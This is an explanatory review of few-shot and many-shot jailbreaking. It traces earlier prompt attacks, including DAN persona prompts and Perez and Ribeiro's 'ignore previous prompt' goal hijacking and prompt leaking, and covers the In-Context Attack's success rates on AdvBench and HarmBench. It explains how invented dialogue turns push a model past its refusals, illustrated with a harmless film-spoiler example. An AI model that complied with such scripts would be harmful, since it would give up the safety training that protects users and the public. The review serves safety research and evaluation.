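# Few-shot jailbreaking: attacks that use example dialogues, from the first prompt attacks to many-shot jailbreaking

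## What is a few-shot jailbreak?

A few-shot jailbreak is a way to get an AI language model to answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker writes a short script in which an AI assistant answers several forbidden requests, adds the request they want answered, and sends the whole script to the model. The model continues whatever text it receives, and another answer may fit the script better than a refusal would. "Jailbreak" is the general word for any input that gets a model to produce what it was trained to refuse, and a "shot" in machine learning is an example. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes the method as prompting a model with a "fictitious dialogue". The dialogue is fictitious because the model under attack never produced the assistant's lines.

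It is a little odd that few-shot jailbreaks ever work. Understanding why they might requires knowing what a language model does with text and how safety training changes that.

### From continuing text to refusing requests

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of one. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A three-paragraph answer takes several hundred of these rounds. Each round's computation depends only on the text so far and the model's weights, which are billions of numbers fixed by training. The prompt is the text that a person or an application supplies. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once.

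In pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer runs the model over an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model is good at continuing documents but rather bad at conversation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that continues the question "What is the capital of France?" with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible document. Lambert also shows how the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, continued the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and some remarks about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B,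 which had also been through the later stages, gave only his name and the dates of his two terms.

That difference comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller and more selective body of text. In the first stage, instruction tuning, the developer shows the model requests paired with good answers. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but only the tokens of the answer count. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model writes answers, a second model trained on human comparisons scores them, and the first model's weights are adjusted to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The recipe that Lambert describes as standard around the launch of ChatGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for instruction tuning, about 100,000 prompts to train the scoring model, and another 100,000 for reinforcement learning.

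Safety training is the part of fine-tuning that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, through supervised examples, reinforcement learning or both. It makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request, and the tokens that open an answer very unlikely. Developers can also add filters that check each request and decide whether to let it through, but those are separate software. The same weights that produce the refusal also still continue a text in keeping with what came before.

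### A chat is one long text

A chatbot's user sees separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens. A short piece of code called the chat template joins the messages and puts special markers around each one to show its role. The traditional roles are "system" for the application developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person's messages, and "assistant" for the model's replies. After the last user message, the template adds a marker that opens an empty assistant turn. The most likely continuation is then an assistant's reply, so the model generates one, token by token, until it produces the marker that ends the turn. Models follow this format very reliably because their developers fine-tuned them on data in that format.

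A model's weights don't change between a user's first question and the second, so the model can take the earlier exchange into account only if the text includes it again. Applications therefore usually send the entire conversation each time, including the earlier replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a documentation page for programmers who connect their own software to the company's Claude models, describes this as the default and adds that earlier assistant messages "don't have to come from Claude". The page's code sample includes a user's greeting, a greeting in return that the programmer made up, and then the real question.

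A programmer may have good reasons to write the assistant's messages, such as showing the model the format of a good reply or resuming a conversation that began elsewhere. But anyone with this kind of access can also write both halves of a conversation that never took place, and an ordinary text message in the assistant's role doesn't show who wrote it.

When Anil and colleagues wrote in April 2024, the consumer chat applications ChatGPT and Claude.ai did not let users insert invented turns, so the plain form of the attack required an API. A user can still type a whole dialogue, with speaker labels, inside one message. The template marks all of it as the user's text, but the model may still attribute parts of it to other speakers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify who is speaking more by how a passage sounds than by the role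 marker around it.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Suppose a prompt lists the word pairs "pomme: apple", "neige: snow" and "livre: book", and ends with "cheval:". Even without any mention of French, English or translation, a capable language model will add "horse", because after three such pairs the English equivalent is by far the most likely next word.

This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Each example is called a demonstration. If the user deletes the three pairs, the effect disappears, and it doesn't carry over to other people using the same model.

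The practice spread with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and tested it on more than two dozen collections of language tasks under three conditions. In the zero-shot condition, the model received an instruction in plain English and no demonstrations. It received one demonstration in the one-shot condition, and in the few-shot condition as many as its context window of 2,048 tokens would hold, typically between 10 and 100.

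GPT-3's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, rose from 64.3% with no demonstrations to 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last figure was then the highest recorded for a system that could not look anything up, even counting systems fine-tuned for the task. The first demonstration added 3.7 points, and all the later ones together added 3.2. Scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, followed a similar pattern, at 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0. So a good part of the benefit can come from the first demonstration, at least on tasks like these. Even with demonstrations, GPT-3 did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

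Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights, and found that larger models often gained more from the examples, as measured by the gap between zero-shot and few-shot performance. They left open whether a model learns a task from scratch as it reads the demonstrations or recognises one it already learned in pretraining, and they meant their terms to cover both. For French vocabulary, recognition is surely the better guess.

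GPT-3 in these tests was a base model. Nobody had taught it to refuse anything, and the demonstrations had no contrary training to overcome.

For GPT-3, "few" meant as many examples as would fit in the context window, up to about a hundred, while studies of few-shot jailbreaks mostly use twenty or fewer. One reason is that each demonstration in a jailbreak contains a full answer, which can run to several paragraphs, and early context windows were small. According to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a plain-language account of the study by Anil and colleagues, a context window at the start of 2023 held only around 4,000 tokens. By the time of that account, some models could take a million or more, which made room for hundreds of demonstrations and so for many-shot jailbreaking.

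### The assistant that will not reveal the ending

The explanation below uses the harmless example of an assistant whose developer has trained it never to reveal how a film ends. A user asks for the ending of *The Glass Harbour*, an invented thriller. The assistant declines, and perhaps offers to describe the first half hour instead. It would also decline if asked about the ending of another film.

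Now the user sends the same question about *The Glass Harbour*, word for word, but puts five exchanges in front of it. In each exchange, a user asks how a different film ends and "the assistant" gives the ending, for example that the detective was dead all along. This is a five-shot prompt because it contains five demonstrations, each made of a request and an answer. They are followed by the target request, which is the one the attacker wants answered.

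The template ends by opening a new assistant turn, which the model has to fill. Safety training has made the model likely to refuse a request for an ending, but the five example exchanges make it more likely to give one, because each of them answers such a request with an ending. If the examples have the stronger effect, the model reveals the last scene.

The user made up all five earlier questions and answers, so the model has not actually broken its rule, although the script makes it look as if it had done so five times. The model has no memory of its own to check the script against, and a real conversation that went the same way could have produced exactly the same text.

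Let *x* be the target request, and let *x*₁, *y*₁ and so on be the invented requests and their answers. The bare prompt is [*x*]. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Zeming Wei, Yifei Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the prompt [*x*₁, *y*₁, …, *x*ₖ, *y*ₖ, *x*] for its In-Context Attack, with *k* demonstrations before the target request. A developer who tests the assistant on bare requests learns how probable a forbidden answer is after [*x*]. The attack depends on how probable the same answer is after the longer prompt. The same weights determine both probabilities, but a low value for one does not prove that the other is low.

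The French word pairs establish a particular task, and the final word is one more instance of it. The demonstrations in a jailbreak can be looser. Zeming Wei and colleagues point out that they may have nothing to do with the subject of the target request. In the stand-in, the invented turns might name the murderers in five detective novels, and the last question might still be about a film. Instead of a shared topic, the common element is then that the assistant answers questions of a sort it would normally turn down.

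An attack with so few examples may well fail. Anthropic expected a model to keep refusing after a handful of such dialogues, but Zeming Wei and colleagues had reported that a few could be enough.

### Attacks that look similar

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST, 2025) defines a jailbreak by the attacker's goal, which is to get around the restrictions on a model's output. The term therefore covers methods that have little else in common, and four of them are easy to confuse with few-shot jailbreaking.

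A persona prompt asks the model to play a character to whom the rule does not apply, such as a film critic who spoils every plot. Other prompts order the model not to refuse, or to start its reply with words of agreement. A machine-optimised suffix is a string of characters, often gibberish to a human reader, that a search program has selected because adding it after the request makes a compliant reply more probable. In a real conversation that escalates, such as Crescendo, which is on NIST's list of attacks, the user begins with innocent questions about the plot and gradually moves towards the last scene. The model itself writes the earlier replies in that conversation.

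A few-shot prompt can look very much like the transcript of such a conversation, but one person wrote both parts. It also contains no argument or command, and the target request is the only thing the model is asked to do.

Both prompts contain the same question about the film *The Glass Harbour* and go to a model with the same weights. Only the text before the question differs, so the puzzle is why training that works on a bare request becomes less effective when examples precede it.

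## Which prompt attacks came before, and when did examples enter them?

The language models of 2020 had no safety training, so the first prompt attacks did not have to overcome refusals. Anyone who wanted offensive text only had to write an opening that such text would naturally follow. Refusals became a common obstacle at the end of 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within about half a year, researchers were describing attacks built from examples, although the first ones mostly aimed to make a model do its task badly.

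### Text for the model to continue

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, took about 100,000 sentences from the web, split each in half, and gave the first halves to five models, including GPT-3 and the smaller GPT-2. Each model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for every opening. An automatic detector then scored the continuations for toxicity, meaning roughly the sort of rudeness that drives people out of a discussion.

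GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and for 50% of the openings that the detector had rated non-toxic. Because one toxic result in 25 was enough to count, these figures don't show how often a single reply would be toxic. Some of the innocuous openings that led every model to produce toxic text just opened a quotation mark or broke off in the middle of a stock phrase.

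The prompts contained no orders and no trickery. They exploited only text completion.

The same study tried several remedies on GPT-2. Further pretraining on non-toxic text was among the more effective, and it cut the share of non-toxic openings with at least one toxic continuation from 48% to 23%. For toxic openings the share fell from 88% to 59%, so they were still much more likely to lead to toxic text. Few-shot jailbreaks also depend on how strongly the prompt influences the model compared with its training.

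### Orders to ignore the developer

By 2022 OpenAI offered versions of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Programmers built applications on them by writing a fixed instruction, such as a request to correct the grammar of a sentence, and pasting the user's text after it. The model received both as one text. If the user typed an instruction instead of a sentence, the model had two instructions and no reliable way to tell which to follow.

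Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, attacked 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples with instructions to disregard the preceding text. They had two aims. In goal hijacking, the attacker tries to make the application print a chosen phrase instead of its normal output, so a grammar checker might print an insult. In prompt leaking, the attacker tries to make it print the developer's hidden instructions, such as the one that makes it a grammar checker. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) sorts later attacks of this type by the same two aims.

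Goal hijacking succeeded in up to 58.6% of attempts when the attack included a hostile phrase. Small changes in wording mattered a lot. The success rate for prompt leaking ranged from 2.9% to 23.6%, depending on the instruction used.

The more capable models were generally easier to hijack. The success rate was 13.8% on text-ada-001 (the smallest model tested), 30.5% on text-davinci-001, and 58.6% on the newer text-davinci-002. This makes sense, because a model that follows instructions better also follows an attacker's instructions better. Success also depended on what the phrase said. Perez and Ribeiro got a harmless phrase printed 70.0% of the time, but a call to kill all humans only 49.3%.

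These attacks exploited instruction following and didn't use examples. Most had no refusal to overcome, since nobody had trained the grammar checker, for example, to withhold anything.

### Characters without rules

ChatGPT refused some requests, and its users quickly started looking for ways around the refusals. The best-known result was DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that a Reddit user posted before the end of 2022. It told ChatGPT to play a character free of the usual restrictions.

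Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, attribute DAN's success to two features. It gave dense instructions on how to play the character, which a model trained to follow instructions would tend to obey. It also required answers to begin with the character's name. In a script, a character's name is normally followed by that character's words, so the model's tendency to complete text also helped the attack.

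For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from Reddit, Discord, websites and public datasets, all shared between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, which averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary prompts. Most of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

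Shen and colleagues tested the prompts on six models with questions from 13 forbidden categories. They reported the attack success rate (ASR), the share of target requests for which a judge counts the attack as successful. Five of the prompts reached an ASR of 95% on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The categories varied widely in seriousness, though. Political lobbying had the highest average ASR across the six models, at 85.5%, followed by legal opinions. Dolly, one of the six, complied with 85.7% of the forbidden questions even without a jailbreak prompt.

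OpenAI responded to these attacks. About 71% of the prompts had success rates below 10% on the version of ChatGPT released on 6 November 2023. But rewording the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%.

Persona prompts could also include an example of the character replying to a user. Rao and colleagues, whose study first appeared in May 2023, tested a prompt about a supposedly uncensored AI. It included a made-up exchange in which a user asked for code and the character replied with a rant about Guantánamo. The exchange is a demonstration, but it was only one part of a long set of instructions, so it's impossible to tell how much it contributed.

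### Few-shot hacking

Rao and colleagues put attacks that use examples in a separate category, "few-shot hacking". They defined a jailbreak much more broadly than usual. In their description, an application joins a developer's prompt *p* to a user's input *x*, and the output of the model *M*, written *M*(*p.x*), should carry out the developer's task *T*. A jailbreak is an input that makes the output serve some other task, *T*′. By this definition, a translation program is jailbroken if an input makes it print an insult or print nothing.

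Rao and colleagues counted prompt injection as a form of jailbreaking, but later writers usually distinguish the two. According to *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024), a jailbreak makes a harmful request look harmless, while prompt injection makes the user's text look like instructions from the system. This distinction doesn't fit few-shot jailbreaks well, because they usually don't disguise the harmful request.

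Rao and colleagues' taxonomy sorted techniques by the level of language they work on. An attacker could work on spelling by putting a request into a simple cipher, or on grammar by leaving a text unfinished in a way that invites a particular ending. The taxonomy classed a plain order to ignore earlier instructions as semantic, because it works through its meaning, and persona prompts as pragmatic, because they invent a situation in which the forbidden answer would be appropriate. It recorded the attacker's aim separately and allowed several labels for one prompt, which was sensible because real prompts often mix techniques.

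The illustration of few-shot hacking used sentiment classification, in which a model labels sentences as positive or negative. The attacker labeled a compliment "negative" and an insult "positive", then added a third sentence with no label. If the model follows the pattern, it gives the third sentence the wrong label.

This attack uses in-context learning against the developer, and a few-shot jailbreak needs the same mechanism. Here, though, the false examples have to override the developer's instructions and the model's knowledge of what words mean, rather than safety training, which does not teach a model to refuse to label a sentence "negative". If the examples override both, the model does its task badly.

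The difference is especially clear in one of the translation attacks, which aimed to stop the translator from working. Its examples were translation requests, each answered with "No", so they taught the translator to misbehave by refusing.

The earlier prompt most similar to the later attack was one for the code-writing task. It began with silly requests, such as a program that simulates eating a hamburger, each followed by a helpful answer, and ended by asking for code to hotwire a car. A safety-trained model might well refuse that last request. But the earlier answers were all harmless, so they showed an assistant being helpful without breaking any rules.

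In their study of many-shot jailbreaking, Anil and colleagues credit Rao and colleagues with proposing few-shot jailbreaking. That seems fair for the general idea of misleading a model with examples, but Rao and colleagues' work only partly contains the specific idea of a script in which an assistant answers one forbidden request after another.

### What counts as success?

Rao and colleagues wrote 55 attacks across four tasks: translation, hate-speech classification, summarisation and writing code. They combined 37 of the attacks with 100 different inputs each, for a total of about 3,700 prompts per model, and tested nine models. These ranged from small versions of GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and included publicly available models such as Meta's OPT. Persona-type fictional scenarios were the most successful technique overall.

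A program counted 50.25% of few-shot attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo as successful, compared with 99.50% for fictional scenarios and 56.94% for direct orders. It looked for signs that the attacker had got what they wanted, such as a target phrase or part of the developer's prompt.

The 50.25% score is doubtful because five other models scored within a hundredth of a point of it. It corresponds to 101 successes in 201 outputs. Models so different in size and training would be unlikely to score so similarly unless the score depended mainly on the prompts and the test. The remaining three models scored between 32% and 53%. When human annotators judged 800 outputs from across the study, the program agreed with them on 462, or 58%.

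The researchers used two other automatic methods to check whether the output still carried out the developer's task. In one, simple programs checked that a translation was in the right language or that a classification was one of the permitted labels. In the other, the researchers described the task to GPT-4 and asked it whether the output had carried it out.

The two methods agreed on only 20,603 of 33,705 outputs, about 61%. Random verdicts with the same success rates would have agreed on about 51%.

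In 9,520 of the disagreements, only GPT-4 recorded a successful attack, and 4,445 of those came from the classification task. The program's design probably explains much of this. If an attack gets a model to swap "hate" and "not hate", the output is still a permitted label, so the program does not record an attack. It therefore could not detect the kind of error that few-shot hacking with flipped labels should produce.

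GPT-4 had to read the attack to judge an output, and sometimes the attack worked on GPT-4 too. It could also mistake the attacker's instruction for the original task and report a successful jailbreak when the tested model had in fact ignored the attack and done its task. Rao and colleagues used the term "jailbreak paradox" for the problem that a model that judges jailbreaks must itself withstand them.

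Human judgement also showed that a definition based on departure from the task makes a weak model look easier to jailbreak than it is. Annotators found that 58% of the sampled outputs from OPT departed from the task, but only 11% gave the attacker what they wanted. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 34% and 18%. OPT was probably confused more often than it was obedient, and the definition counts both.

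### A few-shot attack among thirty

In July 2023 Alexander Wei and colleagues published a test limited to requests that developers had trained their models to refuse. They ran 30 kinds of prompt, including the bare request as a control, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave a harmful answer on the topic of the original request, and put refusals and unclear answers in separate categories. The researchers read and labelled over 5,000 outputs themselves.

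The main set contained 32 requests. It included all 16 examples of harmful prompts from OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4 in its technical report, and 16 requests from Anthropic's collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers. Both companies had used this material to inform their safety training, so their models should have been better defended against these requests than against most others. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful, on-topic answer.

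| Prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| Popular persona prompt ("AIM") | 75% | 0% | 97% |
| Demonstrations in a data format ("few_shot_json") | 53% | 0% | 6% |
| Combination of five simple attacks | 94% | 81% | 3% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simple attacks included instructions not to use the usual wording of a refusal, instructions to open with a cheerful phrase, and encodings that disguise the text. None of these worked very well alone. The combination scored low on GPT-3.5 Turbo because that model couldn't understand the encoded text, and nearly all its answers were unclear.

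Claude v1.3 resisted persona prompts almost completely. Of four taken from a jailbreak-sharing website, three never succeeded against it and the fourth worked on three requests out of 32. Under two of the four, Claude even failed to answer a harmless question whose answer was "unicorn". Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude against harmful role play in particular, but the protection did not extend to other kinds of attack.

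Alexander Wei and colleagues then tested the three strongest attacks on 317 new requests, which GPT-4 had written and which both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked directly. The combination in the table succeeded on 93% of them with GPT-4 and 87% with Claude. They attributed their results to competing objectives, meaning conflicts between safety and the other aims of training, and to mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses both ideas.

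The few-shot entry tied with two persona prompts for fifth place on GPT-4. It succeeded on 17 of 32 requests (53%), and the attacks just above and below it succeeded on 18 and 16, so the exact rank means little. The differences between models are more informative. Claude refused all 32 requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only two, although most of the persona prompts worked on it. Brown and colleagues had found that larger models often gain more from examples, which would fit GPT-4 scoring higher than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the two models also differed in their training, and one attack on two models is weak evidence.

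It is also unclear how much of the 53% was due to the examples, because any part of the prompt could have helped. The prompt described the task as work on a dataset for classifying inappropriate content, which gave the model a seemingly legitimate reason to produce such content. It also fixed the output format. It then listed harmful requests with their answers and ended with the target request and a gap for the answer.

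For two of the simple attacks, the researchers ran a control version that changed the crucial words. For example, demanding a cheerful opening phrase succeeded on 22% of requests with GPT-4, but on only 6% when the phrase was "Hello!". The few-shot attack had no control, so its results couldn't be compared with those of the same prompt without the demonstrations. The few-shot attack also wasn't among the three attacks in the second test.

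Under the experiment's rules, the attacker could send messages through a chat interface but could not alter the message history. The examples therefore had to go in a single user message, as entries in a dataset, without role markers presenting them as the model's own earlier replies.

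## Did a handful of examples defeat safety-trained models?

A handful of examples defeated several safety-trained models from 2023, though the best-defended ones needed more than most people would call a handful. The main evidence comes from Zeming Wei and colleagues, who tested prompts made of invented exchanges and varied the number of exchanges. Any part of the earlier few-shot prompt by Alexander Wei and colleagues could have been responsible for its effect. In Zeming Wei's tests, if the success rate rises between five exchanges and ten, the cause has to be the extra exchanges, or possibly just the extra length.

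### One script for every request

The In-Context Attack takes very little effort because the attacker writes one set of harmful requests and compliant answers and reuses it before every target request. In the film example, someone would write ten exchanges that each give away a film's ending, then paste the same ten above every new question, including the one about *The Glass Harbour*.

Most other attacks are more complex than the In-Context Attack. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a software toolkit for running jailbreaks, divides attacks into four components: a selector that picks promising prompts, a mutator that rewrites them, a constraint that discards those unlikely to work, and an evaluator that checks the answers. Its version of the In-Context Attack uses only the evaluator, since there is nothing to select, rewrite or discard.

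Zeming Wei and colleagues ran each test three times and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance differences between runs. Because they used a fixed set of demonstrations, the averages don't show how much the results depend on which demonstrations are chosen. They presented the attack with a theorem about why it should work and a defence, In-Context Defense, which uses demonstrations of refusal.

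### The results on AdvBench

The first set of target requests came from AdvBench, a benchmark introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a study of machine-optimised suffixes. The relevant part of AdvBench contains 500 harmful instructions on themes such as threats, misinformation and cybercrime. An attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply, though according to the study, a human may need to judge whether it did.

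The table shows the attack success rate for three models. GPT-4 (0613) is the June 2023 version of OpenAI's model. Llama-2-7b is a chat model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and Vicuna-7b is an open chatbot of the same size.

| Model | 1 demonstration | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613) | 0% | 1% | 46% | 81% |
| Llama-2-7b | 0% | 12% | 58% | – |
| Vicuna-7b | 8% | 45% | 87% | – |

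A single demonstration did almost nothing. GPT-3 got more than half of its gain on general-knowledge questions from the first example, but it had no safety training to overcome. One invented exchange seems too little to outweigh safety training, even in Vicuna-7b, the weakest of the three models.

The attack's success rates on GPT-4 and Llama-2-7b rose most between five and ten demonstrations, by about 45 points each. Anyone who had tested GPT-4 with only five would reasonably have concluded that the attack didn't work on it.

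The rise may look more sudden than it was. Suppose the software always picks the most likely continuation, and added demonstrations lower the probability of a refusal from 95% to 85%, then to 70% and 55%. The film assistant would still refuse every time. If a few more demonstrations lowered the probability to 45%, it would reveal the ending every time. A success rate counts only final outcomes, so it would not show the earlier decline from 95% to 55%. Zeming Wei and colleagues also tested only a few prompt lengths, so we don't know exactly where the jump came. It could have been at six demonstrations or at nine.

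With five demonstrations, the attack succeeded nearly four times as often on Vicuna-7b as on Llama-2-7b. The two models have the same number of weights, so size can't explain the difference. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) studied other attacks on six families of models with between 7 and 70 billion weights. They found no correlation between size and resistance within a family, but large differences between families, and concluded that training data and procedures matter far more than size. Differences in training also seem the most likely explanation for the gap between Vicuna-7b and Llama-2-7b.

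Context windows limit how many demonstrations a prompt can include, because the demonstrations, the target request and the new answer all have to fit. Llama-2-7b's window holds 4,096 tokens, so ten demonstrations can average at most about 400 tokens each. GPT-4 (0613) had a window of 8,192 tokens, which leaves about the same space for each of twenty. The highest figures in the table may not be the attack's limit, since GPT-4's rate was still climbing steeply between ten demonstrations and twenty.

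### The results on HarmBench

Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench because research on automated attacks used incompatible tests. They counted at least nine evaluation procedures in earlier work. Their benchmark contains 510 harmful behaviours, 400 text-only and 110 that also involve an image. They chose the behaviours using the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then tried to filter out requests that many people might make for innocent reasons. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) still describes HarmBench as a standardised measure of whether a model robustly refuses under attack.

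The two benchmarks also differ in how much an answer would help a wrongdoer. One member of the HarmBench team searched Google for answers to 20 random AdvBench requests and found answers to half of them. A similar search for 20 of HarmBench's "contextual" requests, which come with specific background material, found no answers. A successful attack on an AdvBench request may therefore give the attacker only what a search engine could find.

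On HarmBench, the In-Context Attack raised GPT-4's compliance rate from 11% to 65%. The gain of 54 percentage points is the better measure of the demonstrations' effect, because GPT-4 complied with some of the requests without them. The effect is still very large, and it shows that the AdvBench result was not specific to one list of requests.

HarmBench's comparison of 18 attack methods did not include the In-Context Attack. It did include a method with a similar name, Stochastic Few-Shot, but that method gives its examples to a second model, which uses them to write attack prompts. The target model receives only the finished prompt. Mazeika and colleagues found the suffix search from the AdvBench study to be the most effective attack on robust models such as Llama 2. That search needed 20 minutes to produce a single prompt for a model with 7 billion weights, while an In-Context Attack takes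 only as long as pasting some text.

### Before and after the many-shot study

Later work, such as *JALMBench* (2025), a benchmark of jailbreaks for models that process audio, tends to date the In-Context Attack to 2023. That date is right for the attack, since the first version of Zeming Wei and colleagues' paper appeared in October 2023, but the figures above come from the third version, dated 25 May 2024.

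Anthropic announced the many-shot jailbreaking study by Anil and colleagues on 2 April 2024, when only the first version of Zeming Wei and colleagues' paper was out. That version can't have included the HarmBench results, because Mazeika and colleagues didn't publish HarmBench until February 2024. GPT-4's 46% and 81% on AdvBench can only be dated with confidence to May 2024, so they are poor evidence of what researchers knew before the many-shot study.

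Zeming Wei and colleagues proposed the attack and the matching defence in October 2023, before Anil and colleagues' work on many-shot jailbreaking. Anil and colleagues cited them for earlier work on few-shot jailbreaking in short contexts.

In an independent test from March 2024, Zhou and colleagues ran 11 kinds of jailbreak, including the In-Context Attack, on ten models. They used requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. They took the settings for each attack from the paper that introduced it, which for the In-Context Attack was the October 2023 version.

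The attack had a 0% success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo and both sizes of Llama 2 tested, and 1% on GPT-4 (0613). The other six models, all open, were much more vulnerable, with rates from 23% on InternLM-7B to 81% on Vicuna-13B. The attack averaged 32% across the ten models, tying for the lowest of the 11 methods. The attacks that Zhou and colleagues adapted from Alexander Wei and colleagues averaged 76%.

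The results of 1% and 81% for the same version of GPT-4 may not conflict. With five demonstrations, Zeming Wei and colleagues got 1% on GPT-4 and 45% on Vicuna-7b, close to Zhou and colleagues' 1% and 51%. If Zhou and colleagues used about five demonstrations, the two studies mostly agree, except on Llama-2-7b, where the result was 12% in one and 0% in the other. The results with ten and twenty demonstrations make it hard to see the In-Context Attack as a minor technique that worked on weakly defended open models, though a reader in the spring of 2024 could fairly have seen it that way.

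### How reliable are the percentages?

Zeming Wei and colleagues searched the answers for standard refusal phrases and backed this up with a judge model. Phrase matching alone is fast but crude, because the program records a success whenever it finds no apology or other typical refusal wording. If a film assistant answered the question about *The Glass Harbour* with a paragraph about the weather, the program would count that as revealing the ending.

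Two of the studies above compared phrase matching with human verdicts. Mazeika and colleagues found that the version used with AdvBench agreed with people about 70% of the time, against 93% for a classifier they had trained for the task. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar program on 400 answers and found it 67% accurate. It wrongly recorded a success for 40% of the answers that people had labelled as failures, and it missed about a quarter of the real successes. GPT-4 Turbo classified 93.5% of the same answers correctly. A judge model is therefore a valuable second check, although Rao and colleagues found that automatic judges often disagree with each other.

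Bad judging probably didn't produce the whole effect. The same procedure gave GPT-4 a rate of 0% with one demonstration and 1% with five, so a constant rate of false alarms can't explain 81% with twenty. False alarms would have to become far more common as the prompt grew longer.

That could happen if a model mistakenly answers one of the forbidden requests in the examples again, instead of the target request. Such an answer contains no refusal, so a phrase matcher would count it as a success. When Mazeika and colleagues gave the AdvBench matcher answers to unrelated harmful requests, it classified only 35% of them correctly. But a judge model that compares the answer with the target request should catch most of these cases. They might account for some of the 81%, but it is hard to believe that they account for most of it.

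Comparisons between the In-Context Attack and other attacks are less reliable. Zeming Wei and colleagues copied their baselines from HarmBench's published results instead of rerunning the other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues, who created HarmBench, had warned that differences in procedure made comparisons across earlier papers "effectively meaningless". Under phrase matching, the number of tokens generated could change the success rate by up to 30%, likely in part because a short excerpt can end before a refusal phrase appears. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens to avoid this, but a copied baseline is a fair comparison only if the new test matches the old one in this and every other respect.

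Success rates without any attack also vary. The AdvBench study recorded 8% for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 with bare requests, higher than the 1% that Zeming Wei and colleagues reported for the June version with five demonstrations before each request. OpenAI may have improved the refusals in the meantime, or the two teams may have judged borderline answers differently. An attack's success rate means little without the rate for bare requests on the same version of the model, judged in the same way.

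None of these percentages measures how useful the answers were. Under HarmBench's rules, a program full of errors still counts as a successful attack if the model clearly tried to write what the request asked for. Mazeika and colleagues chose this standard to test a model's safeguards separately from its competence, so it suits the question of whether an attack defeated safety training.

The developers of these models have since released newer ones, and a rate of 81% on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 doesn't predict how the newer models would respond to the same script. Meanwhile, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, made few-shot attacks considerably stronger against small open models.

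## What kinds of examples were used, and which features mattered?

Every demonstration in the In-Context Attack shows an assistant complying with a harmful request. Other attacks use demonstrations to teach a model different behaviour, such as mislabelling a sentence, answering a polite question with an insult, or saying "yes" to a statement that a psychopath might endorse. But a model can mislabel a film review even if its safety training is working. Several studies that researchers cite alongside few-shot jailbreaks are therefore poor evidence on whether examples can overcome refusals.

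### Examples that lead to wrong labels

In few-shot hacking, the attacker gave the example sentences false labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, left every label correct and changed only the wording of the examples, which is harder to spot.

Suppose a prompt contains eight correctly labeled film reviews, followed by a ninth for the model to classify. A search program finds the words in the eight reviews that most affect the model's answer. It tries small edits to them, such as swapping two letters or replacing a word, and keeps the edit that most lowers the probability of the correct label for the ninth review. Each edited review must stay close in meaning to the original, and the ninth review is not edited.

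Wang and colleagues tested the attack on three fairly small models and four collections of classification tasks. They counted an attack as successful if it turned a right answer into a wrong one. When LLaMA-7B sorted texts by topic, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with one demonstration, 91% with four and 98% with eight. It succeeded less often when the same model classified film reviews, at 42%, 44% and 56%. The edited examples could also mislead a model about texts that the search program had never seen, with a success rate of up to 72% on the topic task.

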